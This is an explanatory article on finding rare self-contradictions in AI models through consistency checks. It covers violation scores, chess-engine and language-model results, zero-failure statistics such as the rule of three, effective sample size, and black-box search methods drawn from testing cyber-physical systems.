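# Searching for rare contradictions in advanced AI models, and what a search that finds none can show

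## Contradictions as proof of error when no one knows the right answer

Consistency testing can find mistakes in an AI model's answers even when no one knows the correct ones. The tester asks the model several related questions and checks whether the answers can all be right. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass this year and a 50% chance that it will not, the tester can tell before any vote that at least one of those numbers is wrong.

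Most tests of AI models use questions whose correct answers people already know. For some tasks, no such answers exist. A forecast about 2035 can't be checked yet. Judges disagree about who should get bail. Chess programs have played far better than any human for years, so no human can say what the true winning chances are in a difficult position. As models overtake people at more tasks, people can check less of the output directly, and contradictions are among the few errors they can still see. But better models also tend to contradict themselves less often, so testers have to decide how to look for failures that may turn up once in thousands of questions, and what to conclude if they find none.

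### Why a contradiction proves an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general form of such a test. A *consistency rule* consists of two relations. P is a relation between inputs that a person can verify, such as "one question is the negation of the other". Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy whenever P holds, such as "the two probabilities add up to one". A model f is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

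P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A *violation* is a set of inputs that satisfies P while the model's answers break Q. Because P holds, the true answers satisfy Q, so at least one of the model's answers must be false, though the violation doesn't show which. Fluri and colleagues used the example of a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. The model must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it answers 40%, someone who knows nothing about football can see that at least one of the figures is wrong.

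Software engineers have tested programs this way since 1998, under the name *metamorphic testing*. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the method to a report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu and illustrates it with squaring. A number and its negative have the same square, so if a program gives different results for the two, a tester knows it is faulty without knowing the correct square. The method's main attraction is its low cost, because once someone has written the relation, a computer can apply it to millions of generated inputs without any labels. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such relations for language tasks from earlier research. Fluri and colleagues extended the method to cases where the right answer is beyond human knowledge, not merely expensive to collect.

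A contradiction proves that a model has made an error, but a model can pass every check and still be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) want developers to train models for consistency, but they warn in *Position* that such training could push a model toward overly conservative answers that avoid contradiction trivially.

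### Putting a number on a violation

Two forecasts that add up to 1.01 break the negation rule, and so do two that add up to 1.9. Testers tell these cases apart with a *violation score*, which measures how badly the answers break the rule. A search for failures also needs this score, because it works by trying inputs that might raise it.

A model might give an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. Fluri and colleagues measure how far the two probabilities are from adding up to one, which here is |0.7 − (1 − 0.5)| = 0.2. They call a violation "strong" only if it exceeds 0.2, so this one does not qualify.

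Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, derive a score from betting. For a forecast p of the event and q of its negation, the score is

V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the two roots are 0.592 and 0.387, their sum is 0.979, and V is 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, roughly its value for the pair 0.5 and 0.6, so this pair clearly fails. The pair is also wrong in a precise sense, because another pair would score better whether or not the event happens. If a forecaster's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities its forecasts gave to what actually happened, replacing 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.604 and 0.396 would raise the score by 0.043, the value of V, in either case.

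The two scores can rank violations differently. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) each have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, so their simple distance is the same. The betting score is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because it gives more weight to discrepancies near 0 and 1. The choice of score therefore affects a search, which will drift toward whatever kind of failure scores highest.

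Andrews and Sarkar use another betting measure, the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by trading with the model's probabilities as prices. It handles any number of linked forecasts at once. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the bettor sells one ticket on each, collects 1.20, and pays out exactly 1 whatever happens. The profit is 0.20 on two tickets, or 0.10 per unit.

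### Hard rules, soft rules and noise

The negation rule is a *hard* rule, meaning it holds whenever the inputs really are an event and its negation. Fluri and colleagues mainly use hard rules, accepting that they will miss some errors so that every violation they find is a real error. A *soft* rule holds most of the time. The usual example is that rewording a question should not change the answer, which is true only if the rewording keeps the meaning.

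Paraphrases often fail to preserve a question's meaning, even when people check them. In one set that Fluri and colleagues tested, one version is whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to "at least 100 deaths" before 2050, and another is whether it will lead to "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties can include the wounded, so a forecaster might reasonably give the second version a higher probability. Fluri and colleagues filtered their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some unsound ones may remain.

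Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests with 36 relations on three older models (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2) and found violations in 18% of tests on average. When they examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real errors, according to Terragni. In the others, a misspelling or paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two answers differed but were both acceptable.

A false-alarm share of 38% is tolerable while real errors are common, but the share rises sharply as models improve. Suppose one paraphrase in a hundred changes the right answer, and a model contradicts itself on one faithful paraphrase in ten thousand. Ten thousand tests would then produce about a hundred false alarms and one real error. Fluri and colleagues nevertheless expect that testers may have to use softer rules as failures become rarer, because such rules apply to far more situations, with people or trusted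 models vetting the apparent contradictions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work the vetting takes. Where possible, it seems better to make the rule strict. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) does this by repeating in every question a paragraph that defines three labels and states that exactly one applies, so that each rule follows from the text of the questions alone.

A language model may answer the same question differently on two runs because of random variation. If two answers break a hard rule, one of them is wrong whatever the cause, and Fluri and colleagues argue that a model which often contradicts itself by chance should not get high-stakes work either. The cause still affects the remedy, because averaging several runs reduces noise but does not remove a settled contradiction. To distinguish noise from settled contradictions, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo each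 question four times in identical words. Strong violations appeared in 6% of cases, compared with around 30% when the four wordings differed, so chance explained less than a fifth of the violations they had found.

### Superhuman chess engines fail rarely

Chess shows what happens to this kind of test when the model is very good. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays above human level. The engine examines possible continuations, called search nodes, and returns a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). With 400 nodes per position, they checked four rules:

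- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.
- **Position mirroring.** Giving each side the other's position leaves the player to move with the same prospects.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the engine's own best move should leave the evaluation roughly where it was. Small shifts are legitimate here, because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on.

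For three of the rules, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Pawnless boards with many pieces are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 random ones for board transformations. The table gives their reported share of positions on which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than each threshold.

| Rule | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
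|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Small discrepancies are common, but mirroring failures above 0.25 are very rare, occurring in about one in 10,000 positions. These rare cases can be severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero because the move had allowed a mating attack.

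Fluri and colleagues then varied the engine's strength, testing only the recommended-move rule. An eightfold increase in nodes, from 400 to 3,200, cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Failures above 0.05 fell from 19.5% of positions to 6.5%, and failures above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. On logarithmic scales, the decline is close to a straight line, with no sign of a point where failures stop.

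Extra computation removes contradictions more slowly than one might hope, but each improvement in the engine still means that random sampling takes longer to find them. A failure above 0.25 appeared about once in 500 positions at 400 nodes, and about once in 3,300 at 3,200 nodes. The sample contained no failures above 0.75 once the engine used 1,600 nodes, but this is weak evidence that none exist. In two other experiments by the same group, directed searches found severe failures more often. One was a genetic search over chess boards, and the other was a legal test that used the model's attention weights to choose which fact to paraphrase.

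Consistency also depends on more than playing strength. The group tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, both tuned to match Leela's strength. The version with an older, hand-written evaluation function was more consistent on most of the rules than the one with a modern neural network, apparently because it needed about fifty times as many nodes to play equally well.

### How consistent are language models?

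The first systematic results for language models, now dated, come from 2023, when Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They checked whether forecasts stayed consistent under negation and paraphrase, moved in a possible direction over time (the 100-metre world record cannot get slower), and obeyed Bayes' rule, P(A|B)·P(B) = P(B|A)·P(A). GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the simple rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, the most complex one. The rate of strong violations fell from 52.6% to 10.9% for negation, from 30.8% to 12.5% for paraphrase, from 42.0% to 16.0% for changes over time, and from 68.6% to 58.8% for Bayes' rule.

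Passing one consistency rule is poor evidence about whether a model will pass the others. When the group tried to reduce violations by instructing GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose to 17.3% and Bayes violations to 68.6%. Paleka and colleagues later built a forecaster that corrects its own answers against related ones, and it improved on the rules they had optimised for but not on others.

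Measurements from 2026 show the same split between easy and hard rules, though the best models are now much more consistent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. One item concerns a newspaper that may be careful or careless, and a textile plant that may close. If the paper is careful with probability 0.258, and the plant closes with probability 0.114 when the paper is careful and 0.374 when it is careless, the overall chance of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. In separate conversations, the model must infer each number from records in the prompt. Potash then compares its direct answer with the answer calculated from its other numbers.

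The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Large gaps, equivalent to about 12 points near even odds, occurred on 2 of 130 checks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 4 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 32 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the seven models. The models passed almost all the simple checks that probabilities add up to one, and gaps were close to zero on the simpler artificial items that stated every number. Every model's average gap was largest when it had to chain several claims together from verbal evidence. Giving the models all the probabilities for such chained claims narrowed the gaps, but Claude Haiku 5.5, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still contradicted themselves noticeably.

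Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from settled contradiction. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's gap persisted. In every model, answers with large gaps had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times those of consistent answers. Part of that difference is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

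Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 linked events about a stock's next-day return, and computed the guaranteed betting profit from each model's answers. The profit varied widely, averaging 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about twice what the pair 0.7 and 0.5 would yield. Chance was not the main reason for GPT-OSS-120B's result, since 95% of its answers were identical over five runs. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a gut feeling that the probability is around 70%, could raise the profit tenfold, while asking about all 14 events together reduced it almost to zero.

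Some current systems still violate even the negation rule. Li and colleagues compared two ways of reading a probability from Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model. When they used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, the probabilities of a statement and its negation missed a total of 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write the probability down, the miss was 0.122, and the errors tended to be in the opposite direction. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, missed by 0.064, five times what its run-to-run noise could explain. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 met the negation rule almost perfectly. A model can also appear well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and still be inconsistent. In *Rethinking Uncertainty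 Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) report that models which appeared well calibrated gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time.

Each of these percentages comes from a set of questions that the researchers chose partly to expose failures, so none of them measures how often a model will contradict itself in ordinary work. Potash, for example, kept only items whose true probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, because almost any model would pass on items near 0 or 1.

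### Three questions about violations

The question "Does this model contradict itself?" can mean at least three things, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another. To state them exactly, a tester needs an *input distribution* D, which specifies how likely each input is in the use or test at issue. V is the set of inputs on which the model breaks the rule.

**Does a violation exist?** One does if V contains any input, regardless of D. A single example is enough to show this, but showing that no violation exists requires a proof that covers every possible input, which Fluri and colleagues note is hard for most properties.

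The most likely violation is the member of V with the highest probability under D. A developer with time to repair only a few failures would want to start with the most likely ones, because users will probably encounter those first.

**How often do violations occur?** The *failure rate* is the total probability of V under D. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs this number to estimate how many failures to expect in use. At a rate of one in a million, a billion queries produce about a thousand failures.

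The overall failure rate can be far higher than the probability of the most likely violation. Suppose the most likely violation has a probability of one in a million, and a million others each have a probability of one in a billion. Together the others produce a failure rate of about one in a thousand, so repairing the most likely one would barely change the total. The share of failures in a directed search can also be misleading. If a genetic algorithm finds a rule broken on half the chess boards it tries, violations certainly exist, but that share depends on how the algorithm picks its boards and is a poor guide to how often a player would run into a violation.

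## The case for random sampling

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to draw inputs at random from the distribution D that the model will face, check each one, and count the failures. If the model breaks a rule on k of n independent draws, k/n estimates the failure rate p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 400,000 gives a standard error of 0.007 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a chess engine and a language model, and the tester doesn't need the weights or a theory of why the model fails. Importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, can also measure the rate, but only if the tester knows how far that distribution departs from D.

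OpenAI now uses random sampling to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers had new models answer real past conversations and counted the bad replies. The test covered four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, more often than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. For smaller changes, it did no better in six of nine categories than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue.

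### When the sample contains no failures

If all n draws are clean, the estimate k/n is zero, but the true rate may not be. The tester can still work out how high the rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. The chance of n clean independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n.

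Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations without complications.

After 3,000 clean draws, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the model answers a million queries a day, that allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the sample can't show that. The upper limit is higher for smaller tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that after a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174.

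### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian tester starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it on the test results. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the probability that the rate exceeds x after n clean draws is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate of about 3/(n + 1), which is again 0.1% for 3,000 draws.

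The two limits are almost equal but mean different things. In the classical version, the failure rate is fixed but unknown, and the 95% describes the method. If testers repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of the limits they calculated would lie above the true rate. Only the Bayesian version gives a probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.1%, and that probability is 95% only for someone who accepts the prior.

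The uniform prior is hard to accept for a good model, since it makes a failure rate above 50% as likely as one below. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior matters. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. A prior centred on the older agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a limit of 0.11%, a sixteenth as much. Some other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative push the limit arbitrarily close to zero. A developer would need to justify its prior for an AI model in the safety case.

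Winkler and colleagues also distinguish the upper limit from the probability that the next case will be a failure, which is the average of the updated distribution. With a uniform prior, this average is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.033% after 3,000 clean draws. A developer planning for the expected number of failures would therefore use about 330 a day, and one planning for a plausible worst case would use 1,000.

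### Independent draws and effective sample size

The n in these formulas is the number of independent draws, which can be far smaller than the number of prompts in a test set. Suppose a tester writes 30 variants of each of 100 questions. If a model that handles one variant usually handles the others too, the 3,000 prompts provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate questions would.

Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per question and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same question. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. All 3,000 prompts count if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, each group of variants counts as a single observation, as Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which leaves 100 observations and an upper limit of 3%. With ρ at 0.74,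 the design effect is 22.5, the effective sample size is about 134, and the limit is about 2.2%, more than twenty times the 0.1% the tester might have reported. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation. The correction is certainly upward, though, because clustering makes a sample with no failures more likely at any given failure rate.

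The value 0.74 comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates. The model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. For the ten-template samples, ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which treat every problem as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 question variants per rule, the correlation was 0.896. That reduced the effective sample size to about 130 and widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

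Consistency tests make this mistake easy. Ten paraphrases of one question yield 45 pairs of answers to compare, but the tester has drawn only one question. It is safer to count the question and all its variants as one trial, which fails if any pair conflicts, and to use the remaining queries for new questions. Similar inputs can still be independent draws. If users often ask nearly the same thing, a random sample of their queries will contain near-duplicates. The draws are not independent when the choice of one input determines the next, as it does by design in a directed search.

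The calculation can also be wrong if a developer keeps testing until the model passes. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of draws, and the developer repairs the model after each failure and starts again until 3,000 draws in a row are clean. If the repairs achieve nothing, each attempt still has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in twenty attempts is 64%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid however often the tester looks at the results. If developers can reliably fix every kind of failure they have seen, this probability is close to the residual failure rate. In simulations based on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell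 into 538 kinds, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%.

### The right inputs and a reliable check

A sample with no contradictions can bound the failure rate only for the distribution it came from. Suppose 1% of the questions a model receives are in Swahili, and the model contradicts itself on a tenth of them. Its failure rate in use is at least 0.1%, but a test in English would miss all of those failures, however large the test is.

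Public safety benchmarks may differ from real use in this way. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real chat queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur adds that the real queries were mostly ordinary requests, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

Sampling from past traffic deals with much of this problem. OpenAI found that rates measured on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, predicted the rates in its own production data surprisingly well. But formulas for sampling error don't account for how traffic may change after the sample is taken, as users start asking new things or a new model attracts different users.

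The check must also recognise every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, a clean sample limits s × p rather than p, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/(sn). A check that misses half the failures would raise a limit of 0.1% to 0.2%. Hard consistency rules suit this requirement well, since a computer can add two probabilities without missing anything, but the resulting limit covers only contradictions.

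Counting failures takes more work when recognising them requires judgement. Li, Hays and colleagues let an AI judge label most sessions while people checked a random share, and corrected the bound for the judge's mistakes. In the 10% test, this reduced the sessions that people had to label from 3,045 to 896 on average, but raised the sessions the agent had to run to 8,943.

### The cost of ruling out rare failures

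The main objection to random sampling is the number of draws it requires. The sample needed to rule out a contradiction rate of p grows as 1/p, so ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many draws, all free of contradictions. The table gives Kaur's figures for the first four rates. The last figure comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which applies the same formula to software with extreme reliability targets.

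| Failure rate to rule out | Clean draws needed at 95% confidence | Failures at a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 a day |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 a day |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10 a day |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | one every 1,000 days |

Three billion draws would equal more than eight years of this model's entire traffic, and a single failure among them would increase the required sample size.

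Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when aircraft makers began to rely on software for flight control. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running, the wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate well.

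Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a program has run for t hours without failing and the tester has no other information, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. A tester who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

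The difficulty remains even if each fault is repaired when it causes a failure, because frequent faults tend to appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

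Some systems escape these limits because testers can run them much faster than in real use. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test would need 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement, compared with 1.14 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. Language models are fairly well suited to faster testing, since testers can send them many queries at once. But checking the answers also takes time, and with very large samples the check itself becomes a source of doubt. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that simulation had made long tests feasible but had shifted the uncertainty to the test equipment and the means of judging its results. For example, in a test of three billion draws, a check that raises one false alarm per million draws would raise 3,000.

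Knowledge of a system's structure can reduce the sample further. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that if a proof covers 99% of the input distribution, sampling the remaining 1% takes a hundredth of the draws. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar reduction for a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In its example, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the estimated chance that the system misses a pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Supporting that estimate by testing the car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops.

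The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Butler and Finelli warned against the same assumption for software. In an experiment they cite, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours might fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence implies, and a century of testing would probably not reveal this. Using a second language model to check the first one's answers has the same problem, because both may fail on the same questions.

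### Many decisions can tolerate higher rates

These arguments rule out random sampling only where a decision depends on an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini themselves recommended designing systems so that the software does not have to be that reliable. British nuclear regulators took this approach. Their guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping system that fails once in 1,000 hours may be acceptable when an attentive driver can correct it, and road tests can demonstrate that rate.

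In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had attributed to them a fixed numerical limit on how low a failure rate testing can establish. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. The limit is already fairly low for AI models, since OpenAI's samples of 100,000 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

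Whether a failure rate of 0.003% is good enough depends on how much harm each failure does. At a million queries a day, there would be 30 failures a day. That may be tolerable if each one is a pair of inconsistent forecasts that an analyst will read before acting, but not if each one could release a dangerous prisoner or empty a bank account. For many uses of AI, a random sample of a few thousand to a few hundred thousand inputs is enough to determine whether the failure rate is acceptable, and a developer who has not drawn one has little justification for quoting any rate.

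Random sampling is a much less efficient way to find failures to study and repair. A developer who wants thirty examples of a contradiction that occurs once in 100,000 queries would have to sample about three million queries.

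## The case for black-box search

Directed search can find rare contradictions with fewer queries than random sampling, because it uses each result to choose the next input. Under the negation rule, a model's probabilities for an event and its negation should sum to 1. Suppose a tester flags sums that are off by more than 0.2, and the sum for one question is off by 0.01 while the sum for another is off by 0.18. Neither is flagged, and random sampling ignores the difference between them. A directed search tries more questions like the second, since a small change might push the error over the limit.

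The methods described here need only black-box access, which means the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Many outside testers can do no more than this, because companies often offer their strongest models only through an online interface. Having the weights doesn't always help. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that engineers can prove some properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. A black-box search also carries over easily from one model to its successor, because it assumes nothing about the model's internals.

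Engineers developed many of these methods for *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls a machine such as a car or an aircraft. They run the system in a simulator and search for disturbances, such as sensor errors or the behaviour of other drivers, that make it break a stated requirement. This search is called *falsification*.

### Turning a requirement into a score

Take the requirement that a car must always keep at least 5 metres from the vehicle in front. If d(t) is the distance at time t, the score for one simulated drive is

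ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5).

A drive in which the closest gap is 7 metres scores 2. If the closest gap is 4 metres, the score is −1, which is negative because the car broke the requirement. A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for closest gaps of 50 metres and 5.1 metres, but the scores of 45 and 0.1 show that the second drive nearly failed. Falsification tools look for disturbances that lower the score until it drops below zero.

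Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, explains why guided black-box search often works better than uniform random testing, which covers a wide range of inputs but is poor at finding failures confined to a small area. Keeping the number of tests low also matters because a self-driving car simulator typically runs in roughly real time, so each test takes at least several seconds.

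Real requirements combine several conditions. Engineers write them in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and each operator has a matching rule for the score:

| Part of the requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| The distance is at least 5 | d − 5 |
| Not A | The score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
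| Always A | The lowest score of A at any time |
| Eventually A | The highest score of A at any time |

Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At every moment, then, at least one of the two separations has to be large enough. With h(t) for the horizontal separation and v(t) for the vertical, the score is

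ρ = min over t of max(h(t) − 500, v(t) − 100).

If the aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically at their closest, the score is the higher of −200 and 50, so the requirement holds with 50 feet to spare. If the vertical separation is instead 80 feet, the score is −20 and the encounter counts as a near mid-air collision.

The formula can also hide the effect of altitude. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically at their closest, the score is 1,500 and a small change in altitude doesn't affect it, so the search can't detect that altitude matters. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate a score in this way. Rescaling the quantities helps, but the tester has to know their ranges, which may not be possible in advance.

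Consistency rules fit the same scheme. If two evaluations of a chess position must agree to within 0.05, the requirement score is 0.05 minus the difference between them. Lowering this score is the same as raising the violation score, so any algorithm that searches for failures in a simulated car can in principle search for contradictions too.

### How the algorithms choose the next test

Suppose the tester controls how the vehicle in front of the car speeds up and brakes during a one-minute simulated drive. Each drive returns one score, and the tester wants to find a negative score in as few drives as possible.

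*Simulated annealing* starts with one drive and makes a small random change to it. If the change lowers the score, the search keeps it. If the change raises the score by Δ, the search keeps it with probability exp(−βΔ), where the tester adjusts β as the search proceeds. The search keeps a change that raises the score by 1 about 37% of the time when β is 1, and 0.7% of the time when β is 5. Without these changes, the search can get stuck on a drive that is the worst of its kind but not a failure. Gentle braking, for example, may never bring the gap below 6 metres however the tester adjusts it, and the search has to pass through some safer drives before it reaches the sudden braking that causes a crash.

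A *genetic algorithm* works on a population of drives. It picks those with the lowest scores, combines parts of them (crossover), makes random changes to the results (mutation), and repeats with the new generation. Crossover can join the dangerous first half of one drive to the dangerous second half of another. Corso and colleagues note that genetic algorithms rely largely on rules of thumb and are not guaranteed to find the worst case, but can work well when the number of possible inputs is very large.

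The *cross-entropy method* adjusts the probability distribution from which it draws tests. The tester might begin with 1,000 drives in which the vehicle in front brakes at 2 metres per second squared on average. None of them fails, but the 100 lowest-scoring drives have average braking of 3.5. The tester refits the distribution to those 100, draws another 1,000 drives, and repeats the process until failures become common. Because the tester selects the lowest-scoring tenth each time, the method can make progress before any drive has failed. It can also estimate the failure rate if the tester weights the results correctly.

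*Bayesian optimization* suits tests that are slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, which predicts the score of each untried drive and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. For example, if the model predicts a score of 4 for one drive, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a score of 6 for another, with a standard deviation of 3, the second looks safer on average. But two standard deviations below the prediction, the second drive's score would be 0, compared with 3 for the first. A search that ranks drives by this lower value tries the second drive next. The usual statistical model, a Gaussian process, becomes impractical when there are many variables or many past tests, so some versions use one model to find promising regions and other models to search within them. Testers can use the same kind of model to estimate failure rates.

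None of these algorithms has to look inside the simulator. But they have to choose an entire drive at once, and the number of possible drives grows exponentially with the length of the drive. With a choice of ten actions each second, there are 10⁶⁰ different one-minute drives.

With *reinforcement learning*, the search learns to choose each disturbance based on what has happened so far, rather than choosing a whole drive in advance, so it can handle long simulations. However, it may need many simulations, and training can be unreliable. Path-planning methods also build a test piece by piece, but they steer toward situations that earlier tests have not reached. Stanford AI Lab describes one that made an adaptive cruise control system fail by moving the car in front in complicated ways that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

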